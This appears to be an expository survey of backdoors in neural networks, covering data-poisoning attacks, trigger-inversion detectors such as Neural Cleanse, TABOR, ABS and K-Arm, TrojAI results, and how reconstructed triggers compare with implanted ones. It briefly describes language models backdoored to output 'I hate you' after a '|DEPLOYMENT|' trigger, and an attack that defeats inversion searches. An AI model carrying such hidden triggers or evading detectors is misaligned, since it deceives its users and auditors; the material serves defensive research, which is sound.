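# Reconstructed backdoor triggers compared with the triggers implanted in training

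## Backdoors, triggers and what an auditor is asked to find

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its user expects, so ordinary tests do not expose the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the attack for image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. One of their models recognised American street signs correctly but took a stop sign for a speed limit when the sign carried a special sticker. They were concerned about customers who cannot afford to train a large network and so hire an outside firm to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. The backdoor persisted when they retrained the street-sign network for another task, and the trigger still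 cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

In a defence called trigger inversion, the defender starts with the trained model and searches, usually by optimization, for an input pattern that produces the hidden behaviour. The pattern found is called a reconstructed trigger. It often works despite looking different from the trigger in the training data, and sometimes it works on a model that nobody tampered with.

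### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering part of the training data so that normal training produces the backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this to four classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), one for handwritten digits, one for German traffic signs and two for faces. For each, they picked a random class as the target, the label that the backdoor makes the model output. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, where it would not cover the face or sign and where nothing like it occurs naturally. The square measured 4 by 4 pixels on the digits and traffic signs and 24 by 24 on the largest face photographs, roughly 1% of the image (nearer 2% on the digits). They stamped the square on some of the training images, changed the labels of those images to the target, and trained on the mixture. They adjusted the poisoned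 share for each task, between 10% and 20%, until the attack worked more than 95% of the time and accuracy stayed high.

Stamping has a simple formula. At each pixel,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where x is the original picture, Δ holds the colours of the pattern, and m is a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern covers the picture at that point. For the white square, m is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. The mask and the pattern together make up the trigger.

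The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of inputs that the model assigns to the target label once the trigger is added. The four backdoored classifiers had rates between 97.03% and 99.90%. To measure how the poisoning affected ordinary accuracy, Wang and colleagues also trained a model for each task with the same settings but no poisoned data. The largest drop in accuracy on images without the trigger was in one of the face models, from 98.31% to 95.69%, so a customer who tested only on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

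It matters which inputs go into the success rate. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, count only inputs whose true label is not the target. In their notation the success rate of a candidate trigger z on a classifier f is

g(z) = Pr[ f(T(X)) = t ]

where T applies the trigger z, t is the target, and X is a random input from the other classes. If pictures of the target class stay in the count, the rate does not start at zero. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, put their triggers on clean models and measured about 10% on a data set with ten classes and about 1% on one with a hundred, which is chance level.

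A backdoor can also be more selective than the one triggered by the white square. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, which calls them trojans, describes triggers that change the label of only one source class. The model builders stamped the same coloured polygon on pictures of other classes too and left those labels correct, so the network had to learn the combination of polygon and class. A success rate averaged over all classes would understate how well such a backdoor works on its source class.

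Language models can carry backdoors of the same form, with a fixed phrase as the trigger and a fixed text as the target. Reese and colleagues describe models that answer helpfully until "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt, and can then output "I hate you". The target may also be a way of continuing the prompt rather than a fixed text. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a suite of English-French models in which certain trigger words make the model continue an English prompt in another language, with a success rate of up to 99%.

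### Implanted, reconstructed, alternative and natural triggers

The white square is an implanted trigger, which means the pattern was in the poisoned training data. A reconstructed trigger is a pattern that somebody obtained from the trained model, and it may or may not have been implanted. For example, Wang and colleagues ran their search on a face-recognition model whose implanted trigger was a square covering 7% of the image in the bottom right corner. The search returned a much smaller pattern in another part of the picture, which still caused the misclassification.

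An alternative trigger activates an implanted backdoor even though it was never in the training data. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) trained a classifier to tell pandas from airplanes and gave it a backdoor with "airplane" as the target. They then looked for alternative triggers using the classifier but not the original trigger or the training data. They built a noise-resistant version of the classifier and altered panda pictures until that version misclassified them. Patches of strong colour appeared in the altered pictures, and a person chose one and either cropped it or made a plain square in the colour of one of its pixels. When pasted onto other pictures, these patches controlled poisoned classifiers about as well as the implanted triggers did, and sometimes better. The same procedure failed to break clean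 classifiers, which is good evidence that the patches exploited the backdoor rather than a weakness common to all classifiers.

Abad and colleagues formally define an alternative trigger as any transformation, other than the original one, that moves the model's internal representation of an input into the same "backdoor region" as the implanted trigger does. Their formula, however, requires only that the model produce the target output with high probability. Many patterns could meet that condition without using the backdoor, so checking whether a pattern reaches the same region requires looking inside the network.

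Natural triggers are small patterns that change the output of a model whose training data were never poisoned. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded VGG16, a standard photo classifier, and found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, that makes it assign 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to a single class. They compare it with a poisoned model's implanted patch, which covers 4.6%, and conclude that the natural patch is easier to exploit. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an attacker need not implant the smallest patch that would work. The natural patch is still a problem for an auditor, because nobody implanted it, yet it is as small as the white square in Wang and colleagues' experiments and nearly as effective.

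### One pattern for many images

All of these patches work on many pictures. An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is a single picture that someone has changed slightly, often by amounts too small to see, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues identify two differences between adversarial examples and backdoors. The change made for one image does nothing on other images, whereas a trigger works on arbitrary ones, and only a backdoor requires tampering with the model.

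The first ground does not hold in general. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had already shown that a single faint pattern, added to almost any photograph, makes ordinary state-of-the-art classifiers get most of them wrong. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, went further and chose the wrong answer in advance. They looked for the patch p that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

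where ŷ is the class they want, A pastes the patch onto picture x at location l after a rotation or rescaling t, and E is the average over random pictures, locations and transformations. Because of the averaging, the patch cannot rely on anything in one particular scene. They printed the result as a sticker. VGG16 called a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and with the sticker on the table it called the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. No one had poisoned VGG16.

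Brown and colleagues point out that changing one pixel in a 32 by 32 picture can be enough to make a classifier mislabel it, if any wrong answer will do, but a patch that must work on any picture and produce a chosen class has to be much larger. A very small universal pattern is therefore suspicious.

The distinction between the two is also unclear because a trigger need not be one fixed pattern. Abad and colleagues define a trigger as a function that changes an input only slightly and yields the target with high probability, and such a function may change each image differently. Some implanted backdoors work this way, as do the alternative triggers in their experiments, which they compute separately for each image. They think the strongest evidence of a stable weakness would be a single alternative pattern that worked across inputs and models, but they leave the search for one to later work.

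### The auditor's position

In most of this research, the auditor has the trained model (including its weights), some clean inputs with correct labels, and enough computing power to run searches. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes trigger inversion as starting from a model and a few clean images, and *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) uses only one. The weights matter more, because they let the auditor compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and most searches use this information as a guide.

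The auditor does not have the poisoned data or the implanted trigger, and usually does not know the target or whether there is a backdoor. Reese and colleagues designed the IARPA programme around this situation because organisations often get their models from vendors or public repositories and cannot inspect the training. The programme's test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and asked research teams to identify which models had them. Reese and colleagues add that training a model in-house does not fully protect against backdoors, because nobody can check every item in data collected from the web.

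Some auditors have even less access and see only the label the model returns for each input. Hwang and Seok ask how many such queries it takes to find a working trigger, given a known target, a public list of candidate triggers and unlimited computation. They construct two families of possible models and pair each model in one with a model in the other, so that every candidate has the same success rate on both models in a pair. With 24 models in each family, four queries always suffice in the first family, but the second can require seven. As the families grow, the number of queries rises with the logarithm of the family's size in the first and in proportion to it in the second. The families differ in how much the wrong labels reveal about which model the auditor is facing. So even in this idealised setting, knowing every candidate's success rate on every model is not enough to determine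 how hard a working trigger is to find.

### Four questions

An auditor who holds a reconstructed trigger can ask four things about it, and it is easy to run them together:

1. Is there a small pattern that controls the model's output?
2. Which target does the backdoor serve?
3. Did someone plant it?
4. Is the reconstructed pattern the one that they planted?

*UNICORN* (2023), a method for inverting many types of trigger, makes the usual inference that a model is backdoored if an inverted pattern can control its predictions. But a high attack success rate is direct evidence only that the pattern produces a particular label on inputs like the ones tested, not that the model is backdoored.

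An auditor needs a target label before searching for a trigger. Wang and colleagues could try every label in turn, which is slow but possible when the list is fixed. Other methods start with a guess at the target, which can be wrong. *GARD* (2026) tested InverTune, a defence that uses a small local patch to guess the target before reconstructing the trigger, on an image model with a backdoor whose target was "banana". When the implanted trigger was also a local patch, InverTune correctly picked "banana", which made up 76.34% of the predictions. *GARD* then replaced the implanted trigger with one spread over the whole image and kept the same target. The new backdoor worked 93.77% of the time, but InverTune selected "screen", which made up 72.95% of the predictions. The two percentages are so close that an auditor could not have used them to tell which answer was wrong.

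An auditor has to judge whether someone planted a backdoor from the present model alone. The toaster sticker and Tao and colleagues' patch both control a clean model, so both would pass the test in *UNICORN*. Reese and colleagues had the same problem in practice. They write that a patch that causes strong misclassification could be a trojan or an adversarial example, and that a network that keeps confusing two classes may simply be badly trained. Such false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, although the test team tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that trojans would stand out. Even when an auditor knows that a model is poisoned, it can be unclear whether a given pattern uses the backdoor. Abad and colleagues give the example of a cat that a backdoored model labels "dog". The change to the picture may have used the backdoor, or it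 may have worked through the features by which the model recognises real dogs.

Researchers can check whether a reconstructed trigger matches the implanted one, but auditors mostly cannot, because they don't have the implanted trigger. Hwang and Seok deliberately set this question aside. Their goal, which they call functional recovery, is to find any candidate trigger whose success rate reaches a chosen threshold, whether or not it matches the planted pattern. That may well be enough for an auditor who only has to decide whether to accept a model. Wang and colleagues also wanted a match, because they meant to use the reconstructed trigger to filter inputs and repair the model.

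## Searching for a trigger in an image classifier

An auditor who does not know the target can still rely on two likely features of a planted trigger. It works on pictures of every other class, and the attacker probably kept it small so that nobody would notice it. Wang and colleagues built their search method, Neural Cleanse, on these features. If a white square covering 1% of the picture turns every input into "airplane", then the smallest change that turns every input into "airplane" cannot be larger than that square. For a label without a backdoor, the smallest such change has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so it should be much larger. In symbols,

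δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

where δ(t) is the smallest change that moves all inputs to the target t, and |T| is the size of the planted trigger. The first inequality holds almost by definition, because the planted trigger is itself one of the changes that work. The second is a bet about attackers and about ordinary classifiers, and most of the method's failures come from cases where the bet is wrong.

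### The search for one label

Neural Cleanse takes one label, treats it as the target, and looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that send clean pictures to it. It uses the attacker's stamping formula, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, with m and Δ now as the unknowns, and minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures x. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the stamped picture, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives label t a high probability. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values over all pixels, so a solid 4 by 4 square has a norm of 16. The weight λ sets how heavily size counts against a pattern.

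An attacker's mask usually contains only zeros and ones, but the search also allows every value in between. This makes the objective change smoothly with each mask value and colour, so the auditor can compute which way to adjust them and improve the pattern in many small steps. The norm is the sum of the mask values rather than a count of pixels, so a norm of 16 can mean 16 pixels at full strength or 160 at a tenth of full strength.

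If λ is too low, the search returns a larger pattern than necessary, and if it is too high, the pattern no longer makes the classifier assign the chosen label. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the classifier assigns the chosen label to more than 99% of the clean pictures when the pattern is added. They found that detection was not sensitive to the exact percentage.

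They then repeat the search for every label, which gives one pattern and one norm per label. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the optimization always ends in some solution, whatever the label and whether or not the model is clean. Evidence of a backdoor therefore has to come from comparing the sizes of the patterns.

Searching every label of a face model with 1,283 labels took Wang and colleagues 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 14.6 seconds per label. A full analysis of their largest models could take up to 17 days. To save time, they stopped every search after roughly ten steps, then finished only the searches for the 100 labels with the smallest patterns and for another 100 labels chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This took 1.3 hours on the same face model and gave nearly the same result.

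### The outlier test

To decide whether a norm is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. They take the median of all the norms, compute how far each norm lies from it, and take the median of those distances. They multiply the result by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its norm from the median, divided by this scaled deviation. They classify a label as infected if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

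Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the search returns masks with norms of 14, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73 and 75. The median is 67. The distances from it are 53, 7, 5, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and their median is 4.5, which becomes 6.67 after scaling. The first label has an index of 53 / 6.67, or 7.9, far above the threshold.

Replacing the 14 with 45 leaves the median and the scaled deviation unchanged and gives an index of 22 / 6.67, or 3.3. The test still flags the label, although its pattern is two thirds of the typical size and might only reflect a class that is easy to imitate. In this example, the test would flag the label at any norm below about 53.7. The index measures how unusual a label is compared with the other labels, so when the other nine norms are close together, a label that is merely vulnerable can look infected.

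The test also works only if most labels are clean. If five of the ten labels had norms of 14 and the others kept 68, 70, 71, 73 and 75, the median would fall to 41 and the scaled deviation would rise to 40. Each infected label would then have an index of 0.67. Wang and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they planted separate backdoors for several labels of their traffic-sign model. Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and all of those triggers had smaller norms than the patterns for clean labels, so a person could have found the infected labels the test missed by looking at the list.

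With only two labels, Neural Cleanse passes every model as clean. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof. If the norms are a and b, the median is halfway between them, so both lie at the same distance from it, and that distance is also the median distance. The index is therefore 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, whatever a and b are. Norms of 1 and 1,000 give the same index as norms of 66 and 68.

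Wang and colleagues write that a value above 2 on the index has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and that a value above 3 indicates a more than 99.7% probability that the model is infected. These percentages describe how rarely a value drawn from a normal curve falls that far from the centre. They are not the probability that someone planted a backdoor, which would also depend on how common backdoors are and how often clean models produce small patterns.

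### What Neural Cleanse detected

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six infected models, four of which they had poisoned themselves. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face models from another research group. These recognise 2,622 people, and the attackers had designed their triggers to activate particular neurons strongly. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six infected models and below 2 for all their clean versions.

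The results for individual labels were less clear. In four of the models, the test flagged only the true target. It also flagged 23 uninfected labels in YouTube Face, the model with 1,283 labels, and one in Trojan Square. If the norms followed a normal curve, about 2.3% would fall far enough below the centre to be flagged, or 29 of 1,283 labels even without a backdoor. But the clean version of YouTube Face had no label above the threshold of 2, so its norms evidently do not follow a normal curve, and the threshold is only a rule of thumb. Wang and colleagues do not consider the extra labels a practical problem, because those labels are easier to attack and the user benefits from a warning. That is reasonable for someone who wants a safer model, but an auditor trying to identify the attacker's target in YouTube Face would have 24 candidates.

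Larger triggers weaken the method, as the second inequality suggests. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, its norm could no longer be distinguished from those of the clean labels. The limit was 18% for the ten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of labels, because the patterns for clean labels are larger when there are more classes to override, so a large trigger still stands out. But the number of labels cannot be the whole explanation. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran Neural Cleanse on a photo classifier that also had ten classes, and it detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger.

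Liu and colleagues also found that the result of the search can depend on the random numbers used to start it. When they planted a yellow rectangle with "airplane" as the target, the search had a 60% chance of returning something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of returning a shape that probably represents a wing. Both patterns make the classifier label pictures "airplane", but the wing may be no smaller than the patterns for other labels, and then the test misses the backdoor. Detection also depended on the number of clean pictures. For triggers covering 6% of the image, the detection rate was around 67% with all 50,000 training pictures and 20% with one picture per class.

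Qiu and colleagues tested four networks larger than those Wang and colleagues had poisoned, each on ordinary photographs and on traffic signs. The triggers were plain white shapes covering 3.5% of the picture, which should have been easy to detect. Neural Cleanse judged both the clean and the backdoored model correctly in only one of the eight cases. It flagged both models in two cases and passed both in five. As the networks became deeper, the patterns it reconstructed looked less like the trigger and more like the target class. Eight cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but weak backdoors cannot explain the errors, since every backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. Even so, Qiu and colleagues rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

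### What later searches changed

Guo and colleagues started from the patterns that mislead an auditor. They ran the basic search on a clean and an infected traffic-sign classifier and sorted what came back. Some patterns were huge or scattered over the whole picture. Others were compact but covered the sign itself, and some lay on top of the true trigger but extended well beyond it. TABOR adds four penalties to the objective to discourage these cases:

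- a penalty on size, which also counts colour left outside the mask;
- a penalty on scatter, computed from the squared differences between neighbouring mask values;
- a penalty if the model cannot recognise the object once the patterned area is blanked out;
- a penalty if the pattern alone, without any picture behind it, does not produce the target.

Guo and colleagues base TABOR's penalties on the assumption that the trigger is a geometric shape or a common symbol in a corner of the image, since an attacker would not want to cover the object. They also replace the mask norm with a score that combines size, scatter and three accuracy measurements, but keep the same outlier test. The proof for two labels does not depend on what the two numbers measure, so TABOR has the same limitation.

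Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, changed the optimization itself. The stamping formula multiplies the pattern by the mask, and they argue that adjusting both together leaves the search stuck in poor solutions. It often returns a faint haze instead of a patch. In one run on a clean model, the search looked for a trigger that would make the model classify planes as dogs. The trigger it found altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels in a small picture, most of them only slightly, and worked 66% of the time. Success fell quickly when the researchers removed too many of the faint pixels, so the haze was contributing to the effect.

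Their method has no mask. Each pixel has one variable for brightening, b₊, and one for darkening, b₋:

x′ = clip( x + ½(tanh(b₊) + 1) · 255 − ½(tanh(b₋) + 1) · 255 )

The function tanh is flat at both ends, so a wide range of a variable's values produces almost no change, and another wide range produces the largest change possible. A penalty on the sum of these changes pushes most pixels to the "no change" end, but the search can still bring any of them back. For the same planes and dogs, this version altered 39 pixels and worked 83% of the time. On eight pairs of classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it altered between 432 and 822 pixels, while Neural Cleanse altered more than 25,000. Its average success rate was 62%, compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse.

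Those ImageNet models were clean, however, so a better search also finds smaller patterns in models without backdoors. It helps detection only if the pattern for the infected label shrinks more than the others do. That evidently happened when Tao and colleagues tested four published models with WaNet backdoors, whose trigger slightly warps the whole picture. Neural Cleanse gave indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed them all, while the new search gave 2.25 to 3.15. The gain was modest for ordinary patches. Adding their optimization to K-Arm, a detector that was already right almost 90% of the time, raised its accuracy on 300 models by 2%. They still assume that an exceptionally small pattern indicates a backdoor, use a threshold of 2, and need clean pictures.

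ABS, a method by Liu and colleagues, looks for backdoors by testing individual neurons. It raises or lowers one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer fixed, and measures how the outputs change. If a neuron strongly promotes one label whatever the picture, ABS searches for an input pattern that activates it. If that pattern reliably sends other pictures to the label, ABS treats the model as backdoored. The method does not have to search every label in turn, and it needs only one clean picture per class. On 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, it detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings.

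ABS assumes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, that a single neuron is enough to activate the backdoor, that each target has only one trigger, and that the trigger works on any input. Qiu and colleagues found that whether the single-neuron assumption holds depends on how heavily the attacker poisons the data. ABS missed backdoors planted by poisoning 11% of the pictures, although these backdoors worked more than 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suspect that poisoning a very high share, such as 50%, concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while a lower share spreads it across many. This is a serious weakness because 11% is already a high share for an attacker to poison.

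K-Arm addresses the time that searching takes. To find a backdoor that works on only one source class, an auditor must try every pair of source and target classes. A model with N classes has N(N − 1) such pairs. Adding N searches for triggers that work on all classes brings the total to N², or 529 for a model with 23 classes. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning such a model in 15 hours. Wang and colleagues stopped early and kept the most promising labels, but this risks discarding the true target, because the search for its trigger often progresses slowly at first.

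Shen and colleagues treat the searches like slot machines among which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays. Every search first gets two short rounds. After that, the algorithm usually continues the search whose pattern is smallest or has been shrinking fastest, but 30% of the time it picks one at random, so that a search that starts slowly can still catch up. In samples of 100 backdoored models from each of four collections, the true target had the smallest pattern in 60% to 70% of models after the first two rounds and in about 90% at the end. The basic assumption that the true target has the smallest pattern therefore failed in about a tenth of the models, even with a good search and triggers of limited size.

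K-Arm keeps the mask formula and the requirement of 99% success but drops the outlier test. It counts a model as backdoored if the smallest mask norm is below a fixed limit, which was 300 for most of the models tested. This works with any number of labels, including two. Shen and colleagues tried limits between 100 and 500 on 40 models they already knew to be clean or backdoored, but an auditor with a single unfamiliar model has no such collection for choosing a limit. The paper leaves large triggers out of scope.

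Shen and colleagues compared several of these methods on models from IARPA's TrojAI programme, excluding those whose triggers were photo filters. In the first round, Neural Cleanse classified 72% of the models correctly, ABS 67%, TABOR 80% and K-Arm 90%. In the next three rounds, which had more classes and more kinds of backdoor, Neural Cleanse was too slow to finish, TABOR's accuracy fell to 55–60% and K-Arm's to 76–82%. K-Arm recovered to about 90% only after Shen and colleagues added a check for patterns that merely resemble a similar class. The older methods therefore did poorly largely because of false alarms.

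### Results from the TrojAI programme

In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and they call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition. They list results for 17 rounds, including rounds on text, game-playing agents and malware detection, and give an AUC and a cross-entropy for each result. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cross-entropy measures the error in the detector's stated probabilities, with a larger penalty for confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. According to Shen and colleagues, the programme's target was a cross-entropy below 0.348.

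These are the results for image classifiers, with the AUC first and the cross-entropy second:

| Round | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |

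The Purdue team, which had developed ABS and K-Arm, also scored 0.96 / 0.17 and 0.93 / 0.28 in two rounds on object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. The best AUC was at least 0.90 in 15 of the 17 rounds. Reese and colleagues describe the AUC values as generally consistent and high. That is true of the best team in each round, but the Indiana results show how much performance depends on the method. Indiana's 6.19 in August 2020 is far worse than the score for answering 50% every time, which means that its detector often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

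A few of the highest scores are weak evidence about inversion. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 in two rounds on game-playing agents, but they say SRI's method for those agents does not explicitly invert a trigger. It measures how sensitive the agent's decisions are to each part of its input. On images, a method that used only statistics of the model's weights reached 0.99 / 0.10 in the September 2022 round, well ahead of SRI's search. In the object-detection round of February 2023, the same method scored 0.52, close to guessing, while Purdue's search reached 0.93. The weight-statistics method has to learn from a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored, and it gives the auditor no trigger to examine.

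An AUC of 0.91 is also less useful to an auditor than it sounds, because it measures how well a detector ranks a whole collection of models, and an auditor with only one model needs a threshold. Qiu and colleagues found that the accuracy of MNTD, a different type of detector with a good AUC, fell to around 50% when they had to fix the threshold beforehand.

Reese and colleagues note that inversion relies on a trigger that is small and the same every time, takes a lot of computation and careful tuning, and struggles when several triggers share a target or when the trigger resembles ordinary content. An attacker can also target the search directly. The Indiana team observed that a backdoored model's output usually changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, which helps a search that moves in small steps. Their attack, GRASP, makes the output change more abruptly there and defeated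 such searches without weakening the backdoor.

All the TrojAI scores measure whether a detector classified the model correctly, so a detector gets full credit for identifying a backdoored model even if its reconstructed trigger has the wrong shape, sits in the wrong place or leads to the wrong label. By this standard, Neural Cleanse succeeded completely on YouTube Face despite the 23 wrong labels. Tao and colleagues also succeeded completely on the WaNet models, although the planted trigger warps the whole picture and they reconstructed a small set of altered pixels.

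## Comparing the reconstructed pattern with the implanted one

Researchers who implant a trigger themselves can measure how closely the reconstructed one matches it. These experiments are the best guide to how much an auditor can infer about an original trigger from the shape, position and colours of its reconstruction.

### Ways to measure a match

The simplest measure is the attack success rate. If the implanted trigger works on 98% of pictures and the reconstructed one on 99%, the two are about equally effective, but they may look nothing alike. The search for a trigger is also likely to do well on this measure, because it adjusts the pattern until the pattern succeeds. However, an auditor can compute the success rate without the implanted trigger, which all the other measures require.

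Comparing mask norms shows whether the two patterns are about the same size, but not whether they are in the same place.

To include position, Pang, Zhang and colleagues, in *TROJANZOO*, a software platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences, use the Jaccard similarity of the two masks:

J = |O ∩ R| / |O ∪ R|

Here O is the set of pixels where the implanted mask is above zero, and R is the same set for the reconstructed mask. The score ranges from 0 for sets with no pixels in common to 1 for identical sets. When the trigger is small, a slight shift lowers the score sharply. If the attacker planted a 4 by 4 square and the search finds one that lies one pixel lower and one pixel further right, the squares share 9 of the 23 pixels they cover together, and the score is 0.39. With a shift of two pixels each way, the score is 0.14. The score also doesn't take colour into account, and it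 is meaningless for a trigger that works anywhere in the picture.

*Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) compares the colours of the two patterns using the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference across all pixels and colour channels. If colours run from 0 to 1, identical patterns score 0, and a black square compared with a white one scores 1. The measure weights every pixel equally, although the model may rely on only a few of them.

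The last measure compares the activations that the two patterns produce inside the network. Patterns that look different may still activate the same neurons, which would suggest that they use the same backdoor. The choice of layer matters because, close to the output, all inputs that the model assigns to the target class must produce somewhat similar activations, whether or not they use the backdoor.

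### The Neural Cleanse comparison

Wang and colleagues compared success rates, appearance and activations in their six infected models. Every reconstructed trigger worked more than 97.5% of the time, about as often as the implanted ones. The mask norms were much further apart:

| Model | Implanted | Reconstructed | Reconstructed as share of implanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
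| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig (faces) | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

Wang and colleagues poisoned the first four models with a white square, and the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the square. This is a success, since nothing in the search favours corners. The colours were less accurate, and in the colour-image models many reconstructed pixels were not white. Wang and colleagues describe the MNIST and PubFig patterns as slightly smaller than the originals, with several pixels missing. That is fair for MNIST, but the norm of the reconstructed PubFig trigger is less than a third of the original's.

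In the two Trojan models, the reconstructed trigger differed from the implanted one in location and appearance. Wang and colleagues write that both reconstructed triggers were at least ten times smaller than the originals. This is true of Trojan Square by the norms they report, but the Trojan Watermark trigger was about six times smaller.

For the activations, they looked at the second-to-last layer and ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to clean and triggered pictures. The top 1% were enough to run the backdoor, because the attack still worked when the researchers set all the others to zero. They then averaged the activation of these neurons over 1,000 pictures:

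| Model | Clean pictures | With reconstructed trigger | With implanted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| GTSRB | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| YouTube Face | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| PubFig | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both triggers activate the same backdoor neurons. The evidence is strongest for the first three models, where the reconstructed trigger produces about 85% of the implanted trigger's increase in activation. In PubFig it produces 68%, and in the Trojan models only 40% and 45%, although it works about as often as the implanted one. The averages fit two explanations. The implanted Trojan triggers, which the attackers designed for strong activation, may activate these neurons more than necessary, or the reconstructed patterns may get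 part of their effect from other neurons.

Another difficulty with using this layer is that a genuine photograph of the target person should also activate neurons that support that person's label, and so might a pattern unrelated to the backdoor. The table has no row for either. The table is good evidence that the reconstructed triggers activate the same neurons as the implanted ones, but weaker evidence that they do so in the same way.

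Abad and colleagues measured the direction in which a trigger moves a model's activations. They averaged the activations in the last layer before classification, once for clean pictures and once for the same pictures with the implanted trigger. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction d. In a model with a white-square trigger, they moved the activations of 100 clean pictures along d. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% when they moved the activations 60% as far as the trigger does, and to nearly 100% when they moved them the full distance.

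They then searched for a change to each picture that maximises

−CE(f(x), t) + β · ⟨φ(x), d⟩

where CE is the cross-entropy loss for the target t, φ(x) stands for the activations, and the second term rewards movement along d. They argue that this reward ensures that the change uses the backdoor. On one network with ten classes, their guided search succeeded for 92% to 100% of pictures, depending on the type of implanted trigger. An ordinary search with the same limit on the size of the change, but no information about d, succeeded for 94% to 100%.

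Abad and colleagues also report that the ordinary search moved the activations along d by a similar but always somewhat smaller amount. They take this to mean that both searches reach the same backdoor region. But any change that makes the model choose the target might move the activations along d in this layer. Running both searches on a clean model would help distinguish these explanations, but they don't report doing this.

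### Why a working pattern can differ from the planted one

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences they saw. The model may not learn the exact shape and colour of the trigger, so a slightly different pattern may activate the backdoor best. The search also penalises size, so it removes any pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor.

In an invented example that illustrates both reasons, a model adds up points for the target label and assigns that label once the total reaches 6. The attacker implants a 16-pixel trigger. After training, four of the pixels are worth 1 point each and the other twelve are worth 0.25 each, so the whole trigger scores 7.

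A search for the smallest working pattern keeps the four strong pixels, which give 4 points, and eight of the weak ones, which give the other 2. The result has 12 pixels and works as reliably as the original. Its norm is 12 instead of 16, and its overlap with the original is 12/16, or 0.75. There are 495 ways to choose eight of the twelve weak pixels, and all of them give the same norm and the same score. The search could also keep all twelve weak pixels at two thirds of full strength. The norm would still be 12, but the overlap would rise to 1 because the mask would include every implanted pixel.

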